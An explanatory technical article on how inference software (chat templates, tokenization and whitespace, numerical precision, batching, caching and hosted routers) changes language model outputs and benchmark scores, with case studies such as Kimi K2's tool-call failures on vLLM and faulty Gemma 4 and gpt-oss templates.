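# How inference software changes language model outputs: chat templates, whitespace, numerical precision and caching

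## What happens between a prompt and a model's answer

Developers release a large language model as a file of numbers called weights. To get an answer from it, someone has to run a program that formats the question, passes it through the weights, picks the words of the reply one after another and decides when to stop. This process is called inference, and the program is called an inference engine. Widely used engines include vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and the transformers library. The inference stack is all the software and hardware between a user's request and the model's answer. Two people can download the same weights, run the same test and get different scores because their stacks differ.

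In August 2025, Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on eleven companies that host it. The test was the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 32 runs per host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while Groq had 86.7%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80.0%. CompactifAI came last at 36.7%, but it sells heavily compressed versions of open models, so it was not really running the same weights. Requests to gpt-oss-120b can specify how much reasoning the model does before it answers, and the testers had asked for high. Azure was using an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting, so every request ran at medium. Microsoft fixed this, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

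### One request, step by step

Suppose a test includes the question "How many minutes are there in three hours?" The evaluation program sends the question as a list of messages. Each message has text and a role, which is "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person's turn, or "assistant" for the model's.

*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that maintains transformers, explains that a language model continues a sequence, even in a chat. The stack therefore applies a chat template, a rule that turns the list of messages into a single string and puts reserved markers, called special tokens, where turns begin and end. In many templates the last marker opens the assistant's turn. If it is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The markers differ between models, even closely related ones. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B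 use different markers although both derive from the same base model.

Next, a tokenizer splits the string into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Each token has an ID number in the model's fixed vocabulary, and from here on the engine handles only these numbers.

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes what that engine does with them. The request joins a queue. At every step, a scheduler decides which requests to advance, and the engine runs those through the model as a batch. New requests join between steps and finished ones leave, so the mix of requests in the batch changes while the engine is still working on a given request. The engine masks each request's tokens from the others, so no text leaks between them, but the size of the batch can still affect the arithmetic.

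In the first phase, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. An operation called attention lets each token draw on the ones before it. To do this, the model computes two vectors per token in every layer, a key and a value, which the engine stores in the KV cache. Prefill ends with the first token of the reply. In the next phase, called decode, the engine feeds in only the newest token, reads the keys and values of all the earlier ones from the cache, and gets one more token out. A reply of 300 tokens takes one prefill pass (more if the engine splits a long prompt into chunks) and 299 decode passes. Each decode pass has to read all the model's weights from memory, so engines tend to serve many requests in the same pass to get more tokens from each read.

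What a pass actually yields is a logit for every token in the vocabulary: a raw score, higher for likelier continuations. The engine can turn the scores $z$ into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits; it equals $\exp((z_1-z_2)/T)$. A low temperature magnifies the gaps and a high one flattens them. With a temperature above zero, the sampler draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. At zero the formula would divide by zero, and engines by convention just take the token with the highest logit. That is greedy decoding. Evaluators like it because it involves no dice, and so ought to give the same answer every time.

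The engine adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the process until the model produces the special token that ends its turn, the text contains a stop string set by the requester, or the reply reaches its length limit. A limit that is too low can invalidate a test. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and it scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

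After the engine has turned the tokens back into text, a parser picks out the parts that matter. It may have to separate a model's reasoning from its answer or recognise a request to use an outside tool. In a mathematics test, it has to find the final number, whether the model wrote "180", "180 minutes" or a paragraph with 180 somewhere in it. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K replies. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.59% because it often picked a number from the middle of the working.

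The scorer then compares the extracted answer with the key, which can also be done in several ways. In 2023 users noticed that LLaMA-65B, then a leading open model, scored much lower on a public leaderboard than in its developers' paper on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of the test. One checked which of the letters A to D had the highest probability, and produced a score of 0.636. Another let the model write a letter, and produced 0.637. The leaderboard's implementation compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, and produced 0.488. The prompts also differed by a few words.

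### How one token redirects an answer

The effects of arithmetic are less intuitive than those of the length limit or the parser. Greedy decoding depends only on the ranking of the logits, so a small error in a logit usually doesn't change the text. But if the error is large enough to swap the top two tokens, a different token enters the sequence, and every later token is conditioned on it. Whether this happens depends on the top-two margin, the gap between the two highest logits.

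In an invented example, the model is about to begin its reply to the question about minutes, and the two leading candidates are "Three", with a logit of 12.00, and "There", with 12.03. Greedy decoding should pick "There". However, engines commonly work in BF16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits, which spaces values between 8 and 16 in steps of 8/128, or 0.0625. The nearest available values to 12.03 are therefore 12.0000 and 12.0625. Because 12.03 is just below their midpoint, 12.03125, it rounds down to 12.00, and the two tokens tie.

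The engine determines which token wins a tie. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that PyTorch, the library that transformers runs on, takes the token with the lower ID, whereas the engine LMDeploy used a parallel routine that picked arbitrarily. Adding the same products in a different order can change the last digits of a sum. If the software gets 12.032 instead of 12.030, the result rounds up to 12.0625 and "There" wins outright, so a difference of 0.002 determines the first word of the reply. The choice hardly matters here, since "Three hours is 180 minutes" and "There are 180 minutes in three hours" are both right, but in a long derivation the two openings may lead to different methods, one of which may go wrong.

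Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, describe two BF16 runs on the same question that diverged when the most likely next token differed between them. The first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. In logits, the gap is about 0.125 in the first run, which is a single BF16 step for scores between 16 and 32, and almost zero in the second. They also found that the top two tokens are often this close in reasoning models, which have many chances to diverge because they write long chains of working before they answer.

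Near-ties are rare at any single token, but a whole answer often contains at least one. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that the margin between the top two tokens fell below 0.001 at 0.7 to 1.4% of steps, or two to four times in a 300-token reply. They ran a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, on 100 GSM8K prompts, once in BF16 and once in FP16, another 16-bit format with finer steps (about 0.008 near 12). The two runs gave different text on 59 prompts. In 30 of the 59, the top two BF16 logits were exactly equal at the step that Du and colleagues examined. On matched prompts where the outputs agreed, the median margin was about 5.9, far too large for a rounding error to reverse. Of the 59 differing pairs, 24 also differed in length, one of them by 236 tokens.

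Outputs can differ even when the number format stays the same. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports asking the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words about where Feynman was born. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The completed replies included 80 different texts. At most 8 of these came from the "New York City" group, so at least 72 came from replies that agreed about Queens and diverged later. Thinking Machines traced the differences to batching, because the engine's arithmetic varied with how many requests it was processing together.

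### Variation and systematic faults

A flip between two tokens with nearly equal scores is not inherently biased toward right or wrong answers, so over many questions some answers should get worse, some should get better, and average accuracy should stay about the same. Verma tested this with prefix caching, in which an engine reuses the KV cache of an earlier request that began with the same tokens. On five sets of 200 GSM8K questions, turning on prefix caching changed the text of 46.9% of Qwen3-8B's replies, but only 1.5% of questions went from right to wrong and about 1.4% from wrong to right. The net change in accuracy was −0.10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.66 between the sets. The text of two other models' replies also changed often, with no clear change in accuracy.

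Azure's old version of vLLM introduced a systematic error. It gave every request less reasoning than the testers had asked for, which lowered the score. Averaging over 32 runs reduces random variation but does not correct this kind of error.

Differences in settings and numerical differences can both affect the same comparison. Pape and colleagues found that one model's scores on one test differed by up to 16.6 points between inference engines. They traced much of the largest gaps to default settings that changed the prompt or the choice of tokens without warning. Users can correct these settings, but numerical differences remained after they were corrected, and no single optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores across models and tests.

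The two are distinct in principle, but a single score is often not enough to tell which is at work. GPQA-Diamond, a popular science test, has only 198 questions. When the research group Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on it with various prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74 to 80%, and Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that the differences were not statistically significant. Variation of about this size is expected, because the standard error of one run on 198 questions is roughly 3 points for a model that gets 77% right. A drop of a few points on a test that size is therefore weak evidence of a fault. A good score is also weak evidence that there is no fault if the test doesn't exercise the faulty part. For example, a mathematics test will not show that a host mangles requests to use tools, which Willison singles out as an area where hosts easily go wrong.

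Variation can cause harm even when the average score is stable. People who asked any of the 1.5% of questions that went from right to wrong would have received a wrong answer, and a stable average does not help an auditor who needs to reproduce one particular answer.

### Where the stack runs

How much of this process a person can inspect depends on who runs the inference software. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines and services in January 2026, of which 121 were programs that people run on their own servers. An evaluator who runs one of these programs chooses the engine version, chat template and number format, and can log the exact tokens the model receives.

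Another 51 were managed platforms, which offer a hosted endpoint, a network address where a customer sends messages and receives answers. The customer may be unable to see any of the steps from the template to the parser. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists reasons why endpoints for the same model behave differently, including quantization (storing the weights in fewer bits), default sampling settings and token limits. Epoch AI considers the choice of provider the largest source of variation in test results for open models. Some of the providers it tried cut replies off well before the limit it had requested.

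The remaining 28 were aggregators or routers, services that forward each request to one of several providers. Two identical requests sent a second apart may therefore run on different engines and hardware. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used the router OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, with eight models and 33 providers. Depending on the model, only 26 to 92% of sentences got the same label all 100 times. For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within providers, so using a single provider would not have eliminated it.

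Higton and colleagues found the same task perfectly reproducible at temperature zero on their own hardware. Thinking Machines' explanation accounts for both this result and the 80 versions of Feynman's life. An engine that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same output. At a shared endpoint, other customers' traffic keeps changing the batch, while someone with a private server can control what else is running.

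## Applying the model's chat template correctly

People who run their own engine can see the exact string the model receives, which is the first thing to check. The chat template that produces this string is a short program, usually in a language called Jinja, which the developer publishes with the weights. It has loops and conditions, and it takes options such as whether the model should reason before answering. The template can have bugs, and two engines can run the same template differently. These errors are easy to miss because the model nearly always still produces a reply.

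### A correct prompt

Suppose a user asks "How many minutes are there in three hours?", the model answers "180", and the user asks "And in five?" The application sends these as three messages. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, uses a layout that many other models share. Its template starts the prompt with a special token that opens a message, the word "user" and a line break. It then adds the first question, a special token that closes the message, and another line break. It wraps the answer "180" the same way, but with "assistant" in place of "user", then wraps the second question like the first. Finally, it adds another opening token, the word "assistant" and a line break. The model continues from there, ideally with "300" and a closing token.

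Qwen3's template also uses the end of the prompt to switch reasoning off. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that the template inserts an empty pair of reasoning tags after the last "assistant", so the model starts writing after what looks like finished reasoning.

OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a more elaborate format called Harmony, and OpenAI warns that the model "will not work correctly" without it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), Harmony sorts the model's output into channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for tool calls and "final" for the answer. A line of text in the system message, such as "Reasoning: low", sets the reasoning level. If the inference software loses this setting, the prompt is still valid, so a fault like Azure's may not cause an error message.

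### Common errors

If the engine leaves off the final opening token and the word "assistant", the prompt ends after "And in five?", and the model might extend the question ("And in five days?") or write text without the structure that the parser looks for. In a test of tool use, this produces too many plain-text replies. Hugging Face notes that some models have no such marker, so its absence is not always a fault.

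Another error is a duplicated start-of-text token. Mistral's format begins with one, which the template supplies, but some tokenizers also add one by default. A program that renders the conversation as a string and then tokenizes it can therefore produce two. Hugging Face warns that duplicates hurt performance, though it gives no figure. The replies may still look normal, so the surest sign is the same token ID appearing twice at the start of the input. Rendering and tokenizing in a single call avoids the problem.

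Using another model's template does more damage. Zephyr-7B's training data had a tag for each speaker, while Mistral-7B-Instruct's had bracketed marks around the user's text. If Zephyr gets the conversation about minutes in Mistral's format, it hasn't been trained to use the brackets to identify the user's text, and little else shows who wrote what. Hugging Face describes the resulting performance as "drastically worse". Replies may contain stray markers or continue past the point where they should end.

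A model's correct template can be replaced before the model reaches the user's machine. A user of Ollama, a program for running models locally, found a short generic template in place of the long one for Google's Gemma 4. According to the diagnosis in *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, the model file probably still contained the right template, but Hugging Face's compatibility layer for Ollama replaced it. Different sizes of one model may also need different templates. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) reports that with reasoning off, the templates of the 12B and 31B Gemma 4 models add an empty reasoning section after the marker for the assistant's turn, and those of the two smaller models do not. The opening of the reply is therefore 14 tokens long in the larger models and 10 in the smaller ones. The study used each model's own template because an opening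 absent from a model's training would probably have disturbed the results more than the difference between sizes.

Tool calls can go wrong because they are converted twice. When a model calls a calculator, for example, the parser converts the call into the application's format, and on the next turn the template converts it back into the model's format. OpenAI's interface, which many other services imitate, stores the tool's arguments as a string of JSON, a text format for structured data. But some templates are written to take the structured data itself instead of a string.

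*Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, describes how this can cause a loop in Gemma 4, whose native tool calls are not JSON. The template pastes the JSON string inside Gemma's own braces, which produces a hybrid valid in neither format. The model imitates the hybrid in its next call, the parser fails on it, and the application retries with the bad call still in the history. As a result, the first call in a session works but later ones fail. This diagnosis comes from a forum thread, not a controlled test, but other users report similar symptoms. *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent* describes an agent on Azure that handled a couple of tool calls correctly but, on questions that needed about five or more, at some point returned a raw tool call as its final answer. Its developer had spent weeks on the problem without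 finding the cause.

### Whether to keep earlier reasoning

A reasoning model may write "Three times sixty is 180" before answering "180". Whether the template should include that reasoning on the next turn depends on the model.

In its model card, OpenAI tells developers to remove reasoning from past assistant turns. The code in OpenAI's Harmony library, however, can drop reasoning only if the latest assistant message is a final answer, so the model keeps its reasoning during a chain of tool calls. Even then, the code drops only the reasoning that came before the first final answer in the conversation.

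Within months, Alibaba's Qwen team reversed its advice on whether to keep a model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history. In February 2026, the model card for Qwen3.5 advised against keeping it. The supplied template removed it, but developers whose software did not use that template had to remove it themselves. In April, the card for Qwen3.6, which Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-27B-MTP-GGUF* reproduces, dropped this advice and described a new option to preserve the reasoning. The option is on by default in Qwen3.8, according to LM Studio's *Qwen3.8 27B*. An application that strips the reasoning itself, which was correct for Qwen3.5, would override this default.

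Keeping the reasoning tends to help on tasks with many tool calls. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found gains of about 2 to 5% for Qwen3 reasoning models on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of tool use. *DeepTool* (2026) found that its model did better on all seven benchmarks when it kept its reasoning between tool calls. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model designed to carry its full reasoning forward and reports that this helped most in software engineering and long searches for information.

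However, most of the benefit of reasoning may come from doing it afresh at each turn. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) separated the effect of new reasoning from that of keeping earlier reasoning by measuring how often agents violated a task's requirements. Reasoning in the current turn greatly reduced violations, and keeping the earlier reasoning too added at most 7.6% of that benefit (one-sided 95% upper bound). In some of these runs, however, most visible replies contained a short note of the reasoning, so deletion did not remove all of it. Keeping the reasoning helped more in longer episodes of sixteen turns.

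Keeping a model's earlier reasoning has mixed results in ordinary conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash with and without its earlier reasoning. Keeping the reasoning raised the model's average margin in bargaining from 0.51 to 0.57, but lowered its average scores in social role-play and emotional support and reduced the donations it obtained in a persuasion task. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) concludes from 72 experimental cells that the effect of deleting reasoning depends on the model.

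An evaluator should test with the rule that the deployed application uses, over sessions of similar length, rather than pick whichever setting gives the higher score. The test also needs to detect accidental deletion, which happened to users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

### Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is a detailed account of template faults in practice. Its author wanted to run Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reproduce the tool use of Moonshot's own service. The test was Moonshot's K2-Vendor-Verifier, which sends 4,000 requests and checks each tool call against the tool's schema, the formal description of the arguments it accepts. Moonshot's service made 1,286 calls, all valid, and its faster "Turbo" version made 1,301. On version 0.11.0 of vLLM, the same model produced only 218 valid calls.

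Most of the missing calls had come out as plain text, so the author checked the prompt first. They rendered it outside vLLM with the tokenizer's function, then sent the finished string to a lower-level endpoint that does not apply a template. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights and engine were the same, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template.

The prompt had been ending right after the user's message because vLLM was not passing on `add_generation_prompt`, the option a caller sets to open the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed only the options that the tokenizer's function explicitly named. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra options, so vLLM dropped it without a warning. Moonshot's team fixed the model's files by declaring the option explicitly, and the author proposed a change to vLLM that lets standard template options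 through.

A second fault affected conversations with earlier tool calls. When an assistant message only calls a tool, its text is often an empty string. vLLM uses lists internally for all message content, so it converted that string into a list containing one empty piece of text. Kimi's template was written for strings, so it printed the list itself, including brackets, braces and quotation marks, at the start of the model's earlier turn in the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to handle both strings and lists.

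The remaining cause was in the parser. Kimi's tool calls have identifiers of the form "functions.[tool name]:[number]". If the history contains identifiers in another style, perhaps from a different system, the model may imitate them and write, for example, "search:2". vLLM's parser discarded any call whose identifier had no dot, even if the rest of the call was valid. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming all the identifiers in the history before passing it to the model, and its team recommended that other hosts do the same. The first two repairs also made odd identifiers rarer, because a correctly formatted history gave the model less to copy. The author also proposed a more tolerant parser.

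| Setup | Tool calls | Invalid | Valid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 |
| vLLM, first run | 248 | 30 | 218 |
| vLLM, after the repairs | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 |

The last row comes from the post's table of results, but the post's text gives 971 valid calls and 316 errors, which add up to 1,287 calls instead of 1,325. The figures may come from two different runs. Either way, the number of valid calls more than quadrupled. The post attributes most of the original failures to the missing option but does not measure how much each repair contributed.

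About a quarter of the calls still failed. Some failed because the model called tools that were missing from the current request, such as an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to block any token that would lead to an undeclared tool. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. The official service's perfect record therefore depends partly on software that does not come with the weights. The model also did not always call tools at the right time. On vLLM, about 82% of its calls came where the benchmark required one, and it made about 85% of the required calls.

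Ordinary monitoring would probably have missed these problems. After the repairs, 3,997 of the 4,000 requests completed successfully, and the finish counts from the broken run add up to the same number.

### Faulty official templates

Kimi's template and vLLM each worked as designed but failed together. Sometimes the official template itself is wrong, or it is unclear what counts as official.

Days after OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, a user on Hugging Face compared its template with OpenAI's published guide to Harmony. The template treated any text before a tool call as private reasoning, although the guide allows a visible message there. It also kept old reasoning before tool calls and left out a marker for the argument type. A Hugging Face developer replied that they had generally followed the output of OpenAI's library instead of the guide, because much was still changing. Another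 user noticed that the template and the guide used different tokens to close past replies. An OpenAI developer answered that the guide was wrong. The model writes a special "return" token when it finishes, but an ordinary end token should replace it in later prompts.

The same pair of tokens caused a fault in llama.cpp. When a new message arrived, the engine formatted the conversation with and without it, and used the length of the old string to find where the new text began. As llama.cpp's *chat* explains, the template closed the last reply with the "return" token in the old string but with the end token in the new one. The "return" token is three characters longer when written out, so llama.cpp cut three characters too many and removed the beginning of the next start marker. The rest of the marker was then ordinary text instead of a special token.

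Both the chat template for Google's Gemma 4 and vLLM's support for the model needed fixes in 2026. In *fix: chat template*, the developer lucianommartins lists problems in the official template, which wrote empty values in the wrong notation, lost reasoning in multi-turn tool use and left some turn markers unbalanced. It also silently produced malformed calls when arguments arrived as a string, whereas the new version raises an error. In April, bbrowning (2026) had submitted separate fixes to vLLM for Gemma 4's reasoning, tool calls and template. vLLM's guide recommended a special template for the model, but a user on version 0.20.0 reports in *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?* that it left out reasoning during tool calls. Going back to the model's own template solved the problem.

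A later proposal, *fix: chat_template, keep tool-call reasoning across later user turns*, reports that Google's July repair was incomplete because the template still dropped the reasoning behind a tool call once the user sent another message. Dropping it changed text that the engine had already processed, which made 27.5% of the cached prompt unusable. *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use* raises the opposite concern about Gemma 4, that putting earlier reasoning back into the prompt may make the model repeat itself word for word. Neither problem affects single questions, so ordinary benchmarks would not catch them.

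The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs* reports that Google's update raised the 31B model's score on the telecoms part of Tau2, a test of customer-service agents, by 10.1 points to 62.7%. Scores on four other tests rose by between 0.4 and 4.5 points. The update also addressed truncated replies, so tool-call formatting may not account for all of these gains. Google kept the name "Gemma 4", so two scores published under that name may refer to different versions.

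One problem with Qwen's chat template lasted for several versions. In *Qwen 3.5 tool calling*, fcorneli reports having to patch the LangChain library because the template needed structured arguments instead of a JSON string. The same complaint was still open on Qwen3.8's Hugging Face page, where users reported that string arguments crashed the template.

Volunteers publish replacement chat templates. Frédéric Guigand's *Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 & 3.8* lists dozens of repairs, many for differences between engines. Transformers runs templates in Python, while llama.cpp and LM Studio use other Jinja interpreters that do not support every Python feature. In one of these interpreters, an instruction to remove a tag from a message could delete the entire message if the message began with that tag.

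These replacements also change behaviour on purpose. Guigand's template lowers the default reasoning effort from "xhigh" to "medium" and avoids inserting empty reasoning tags into the history. *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM* keeps those empty tags because the official format includes them. An evaluator who installs either template may fix a real fault, but is then testing a different setup from the one Alibaba released and should name the template in the results.

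### Templates in benchmark software

Benchmark software often lets the user choose whether to apply the chat template. In lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, the option `--apply_chat_template` turns the template on. According to the harness's documentation, this changes the separator before the answer as well as the markers. It also splits worked examples into separate conversation turns, instead of putting them in one block of text with the question, unless the user disables this.

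The harness can also start the reply with a phrase such as "The answer is:". This is risky with reasoning models because, according to Hugging Face, pre-writing part of the answer closes the reasoning section before the model has begun. The harness can run tests that score the probability of each answer option through a completion endpoint, which accepts a finished string, but not through a chat endpoint, which applies the template itself.

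Measurements conflict on whether a chat model does best with its template. *Chat Templates*, an essay from Asimov's Addendum, cites scores for Llama 2 of 53.1% with the template and 46.29% without. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) kept the content of mathematics prompts fixed and found that the template lowered the accuracy of all six models tested, usually by a substantial amount.

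Output limits may explain some of these conflicts. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) examined an earlier finding that irrelevant documents in a prompt can improve a model's answers. It tested Llama 3 with no extra documents and with fourteen random ones:

| Llama 3 setup | No documents | Fourteen documents |
|---|---:|---:|
| No template | 14.62% | 67.93% |
| Template | 67.53% | 35.15% |
| Template and higher output limit | 77.74% | 80.77% |

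Irrelevant documents appear to help greatly without the template and to do great harm with it. Raising the output limit removes most of this difference. Under the original limit, Llama 2 did much worse with the template, and more than half of its wrong answers were cut off. Many of these stopped during an introduction such as "Here is the answer", before the answer itself. A low score with a template may therefore only reflect an output limit set for shorter replies.

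The template affects more than accuracy. *As a Language Model* (2026) found that it changes how a model describes itself, even with the same weights. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models wrote metaphors about time. Most called time a river or a weaver with templates, but the answers were much more varied without them, including a mirror, a currency and a shadow.

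An evaluator who wants to predict how a deployed chat model will behave should use the deployment's template and allow enough tokens for the reply. A plain prompt makes more sense for comparing a chat model with its base model, since both then receive the same input. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models this way, then repeated the test with the template. In both cases, the chat models agreed with a reference ranking more closely than the base models did, but the size of the margins changed considerably for some models.

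### Checking the rendered prompt

To check the template, an evaluator can first record its exact version and options and confirm that the engine has loaded that file and not a substitute. The evaluator can then render a few conversations outside the engine, using the developer's library if there is one, and read the results. Missing turn markers and lists printed as literal text are usually obvious.

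Others are not, so the next step is to compare token IDs. vLLM's post calls them the only certain evidence of what the model received, and notes that some interfaces can return them. The first position where the two sequences differ usually indicates the cause. If the engine does not return its IDs, the evaluator can repeat the Kimi experiment by sending the same conversation once through the chat endpoint and once as a finished string through the completion endpoint, with identical settings. A large difference in results suggests a template problem. However, the completion endpoint may add its own start-of-text token, which would introduce a new error into the test.

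*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* checked every prompt in this spirit, by tokenizing it and converting it back to text before the evaluation. A smaller set is enough for routine use if it includes the histories that cause trouble:

- a single question, with and without a system message;
- several turns, with reasoning in the earlier ones;
- an assistant message that calls a tool and has no text;
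- tool arguments as a JSON string and as structured data;
- a tool result followed by another user message;
- tool-call identifiers from a different system.

For each history, the evaluator should also save the model's raw output before it is parsed. The Kimi post used this method to find the calls that vLLM was discarding. In a longer session, each prompt should normally begin with the same tokens as the previous prompt and reply. If it doesn't, either the template is removing old reasoning on purpose or something has rewritten the history.

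These checks show whether the engine follows the template, but the template itself may be wrong, as with gpt-oss and Gemma 4. Comparing the engine's output with that of the developer's own service can expose such errors, and Moonshot publishes its Vendor Verifier for this purpose. The evaluator has to account for extra steps in the official service, such as the Enforcer and the renaming of identifiers.

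## Controlling spaces, separators and token boundaries

Even with the right template, the evaluator has to decide how to lay out the text inside it, including whether a space follows a colon, what separates one example question from the next, and where the prompt ends. These choices can change the tokens the model receives, and sometimes its answer, even though a human reader hardly notices them.

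### Why a space belongs to the next word

When developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary, they usually split the training text just before each space, so words enter the vocabulary with a leading space, never a trailing one. Single letters can also have a leading space. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" has the ID 35 and " D", with a space, has the ID 423 (*Mind the Gap*, 2025). The model has to learn from its training data that the two stand for the same letter.

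Suppose a test turns the earlier question about minutes into multiple choice, with 180 as option A, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The scorer takes the letter with the highest probability as the next token. In ordinary text a space follows the colon, so the model puts most of its probability on the letters with a space. The numbers here are invented:

| Next token after "Answer:" | A | B | C | D |
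|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Letter with a space | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Letter alone | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A scorer that reads the top row marks the model correct, but one that reads the bottom row picks B based on about 1% of the probability.

If the prompt ends with "Answer: " instead, the space becomes its own token and the sensible continuations are the bare letters. The scorer can read those, but the tokenizer would not normally produce a lone space followed by a letter, so the model has had little training on that sequence.

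*Mind the Gap* compared these two setups, each with the matching letters, on 15 models. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, every model did better with the space attached to the letter, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of them. Most gains were small. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5% to 63.9%, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct from 82.3% to 82.6%. But Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 81.9% to 83.2%, passing Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to rank first. Qwen 2.5 72B also had the largest gap, 11.7 points, on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag. Attaching the space also brought models' confidence closer to their accuracy. For Gemma 3 4B, the average difference between the two fell from 7.4 points to 1.7.

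Matching the answer token to the option letters in the question seems to matter little. Those letters are usually bare, so a bare-letter answer repeats a token already in the prompt, which is a reasonable argument for using one. *Mind the Gap* tested this by adding a space before each option so that the spaced letter would match instead, and the spaced letter's lead over the bare one did not grow. Replacing the letters with numbers removed the gap entirely for Llama 3.1 8B, because its tokenizer separates a space from the digit after it and both setups therefore end in the same token.

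In lm-evaluation-harness, the `target_delimiter` setting controls what goes between the prompt and each answer. The default is a space, so the harness scores " A" after "Answer:". According to the documentation, turning on the chat template changes the delimiter to an empty string, because a chat reply does not normally begin with a space. The harness then scores "A" directly after the marker for the assistant's turn, so runs with and without the template score different tokens. An evaluator who empties the delimiter by hand without using the template gets "Answer:A". The documentation's example of a prefix for the reply, "The answer is: ", ends in a space, so anyone who copies it should check where that space ends up.

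### Repairing a broken boundary

For a multiple-choice test, the remedy is to move the space from the end of the prompt to the start of the answer. Free writing is harder, because a prompt such as half-finished code may stop in the middle of a token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call this the partial token problem. For example, Llama 3.2 1B has a single token for " processing". If a prompt ends with "natural language processin", the tokenizer splits the last word into " process" and "in", and the model gives the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002. This is because those two tokens were never followed by "g" in training, where the tokenizer would have used the single token.

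English prompts that end with a whole word and no trailing space avoid the problem. Chat messages generally do too, because special tokens separate the prompt from the reply. Chinese does not put spaces between words, and in a sample of Chinese Wikipedia, 14 to 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. For German, which has long compound words, the range was 3 to 38%. Code is worse because tokenizers merge runs of punctuation. With every tokenizer except Gemma's, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token.

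Xu and colleagues asked models to copy a text and supplied the first part of the copy, cut at one of these boundaries. Qwen3-32B continued correctly 15% of the time in Chinese, 16% in German and 5% in code. When they moved the cut back to the previous token boundary, accuracy rose to 94%, 89% and 88%. Larger models were affected as much as smaller ones or more, perhaps because they had learned more precisely which token sequences occur.

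Token healing automates this step back. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) describes a program that tokenizes the prompt, removes the last token, and then restricts the model's next token to those that begin with the removed text. If the prompt is "In the kingdom of the blind, the " with a stray space at the end, the program removes the space and the model generates " one".

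Token healing goes back one token, which may not be enough. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 99% in Chinese and 94% in code, but only to 83% in German. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) used a version that goes back as many tokens as necessary. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, this version made very little difference with the tokenizers of Llama and GPT-4. Models with another tokenizer could not write valid code without it, probably because the prompts ended in the middle of one of that tokenizer's tokens.

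An exact solution must consider every token sequence whose text begins with the prompt and weight each by its probability. ByteSampler, which searches a tree of these sequences, scored 100% in all three domains Xu and colleagues tested, and needed about one extra pass through the model on average.

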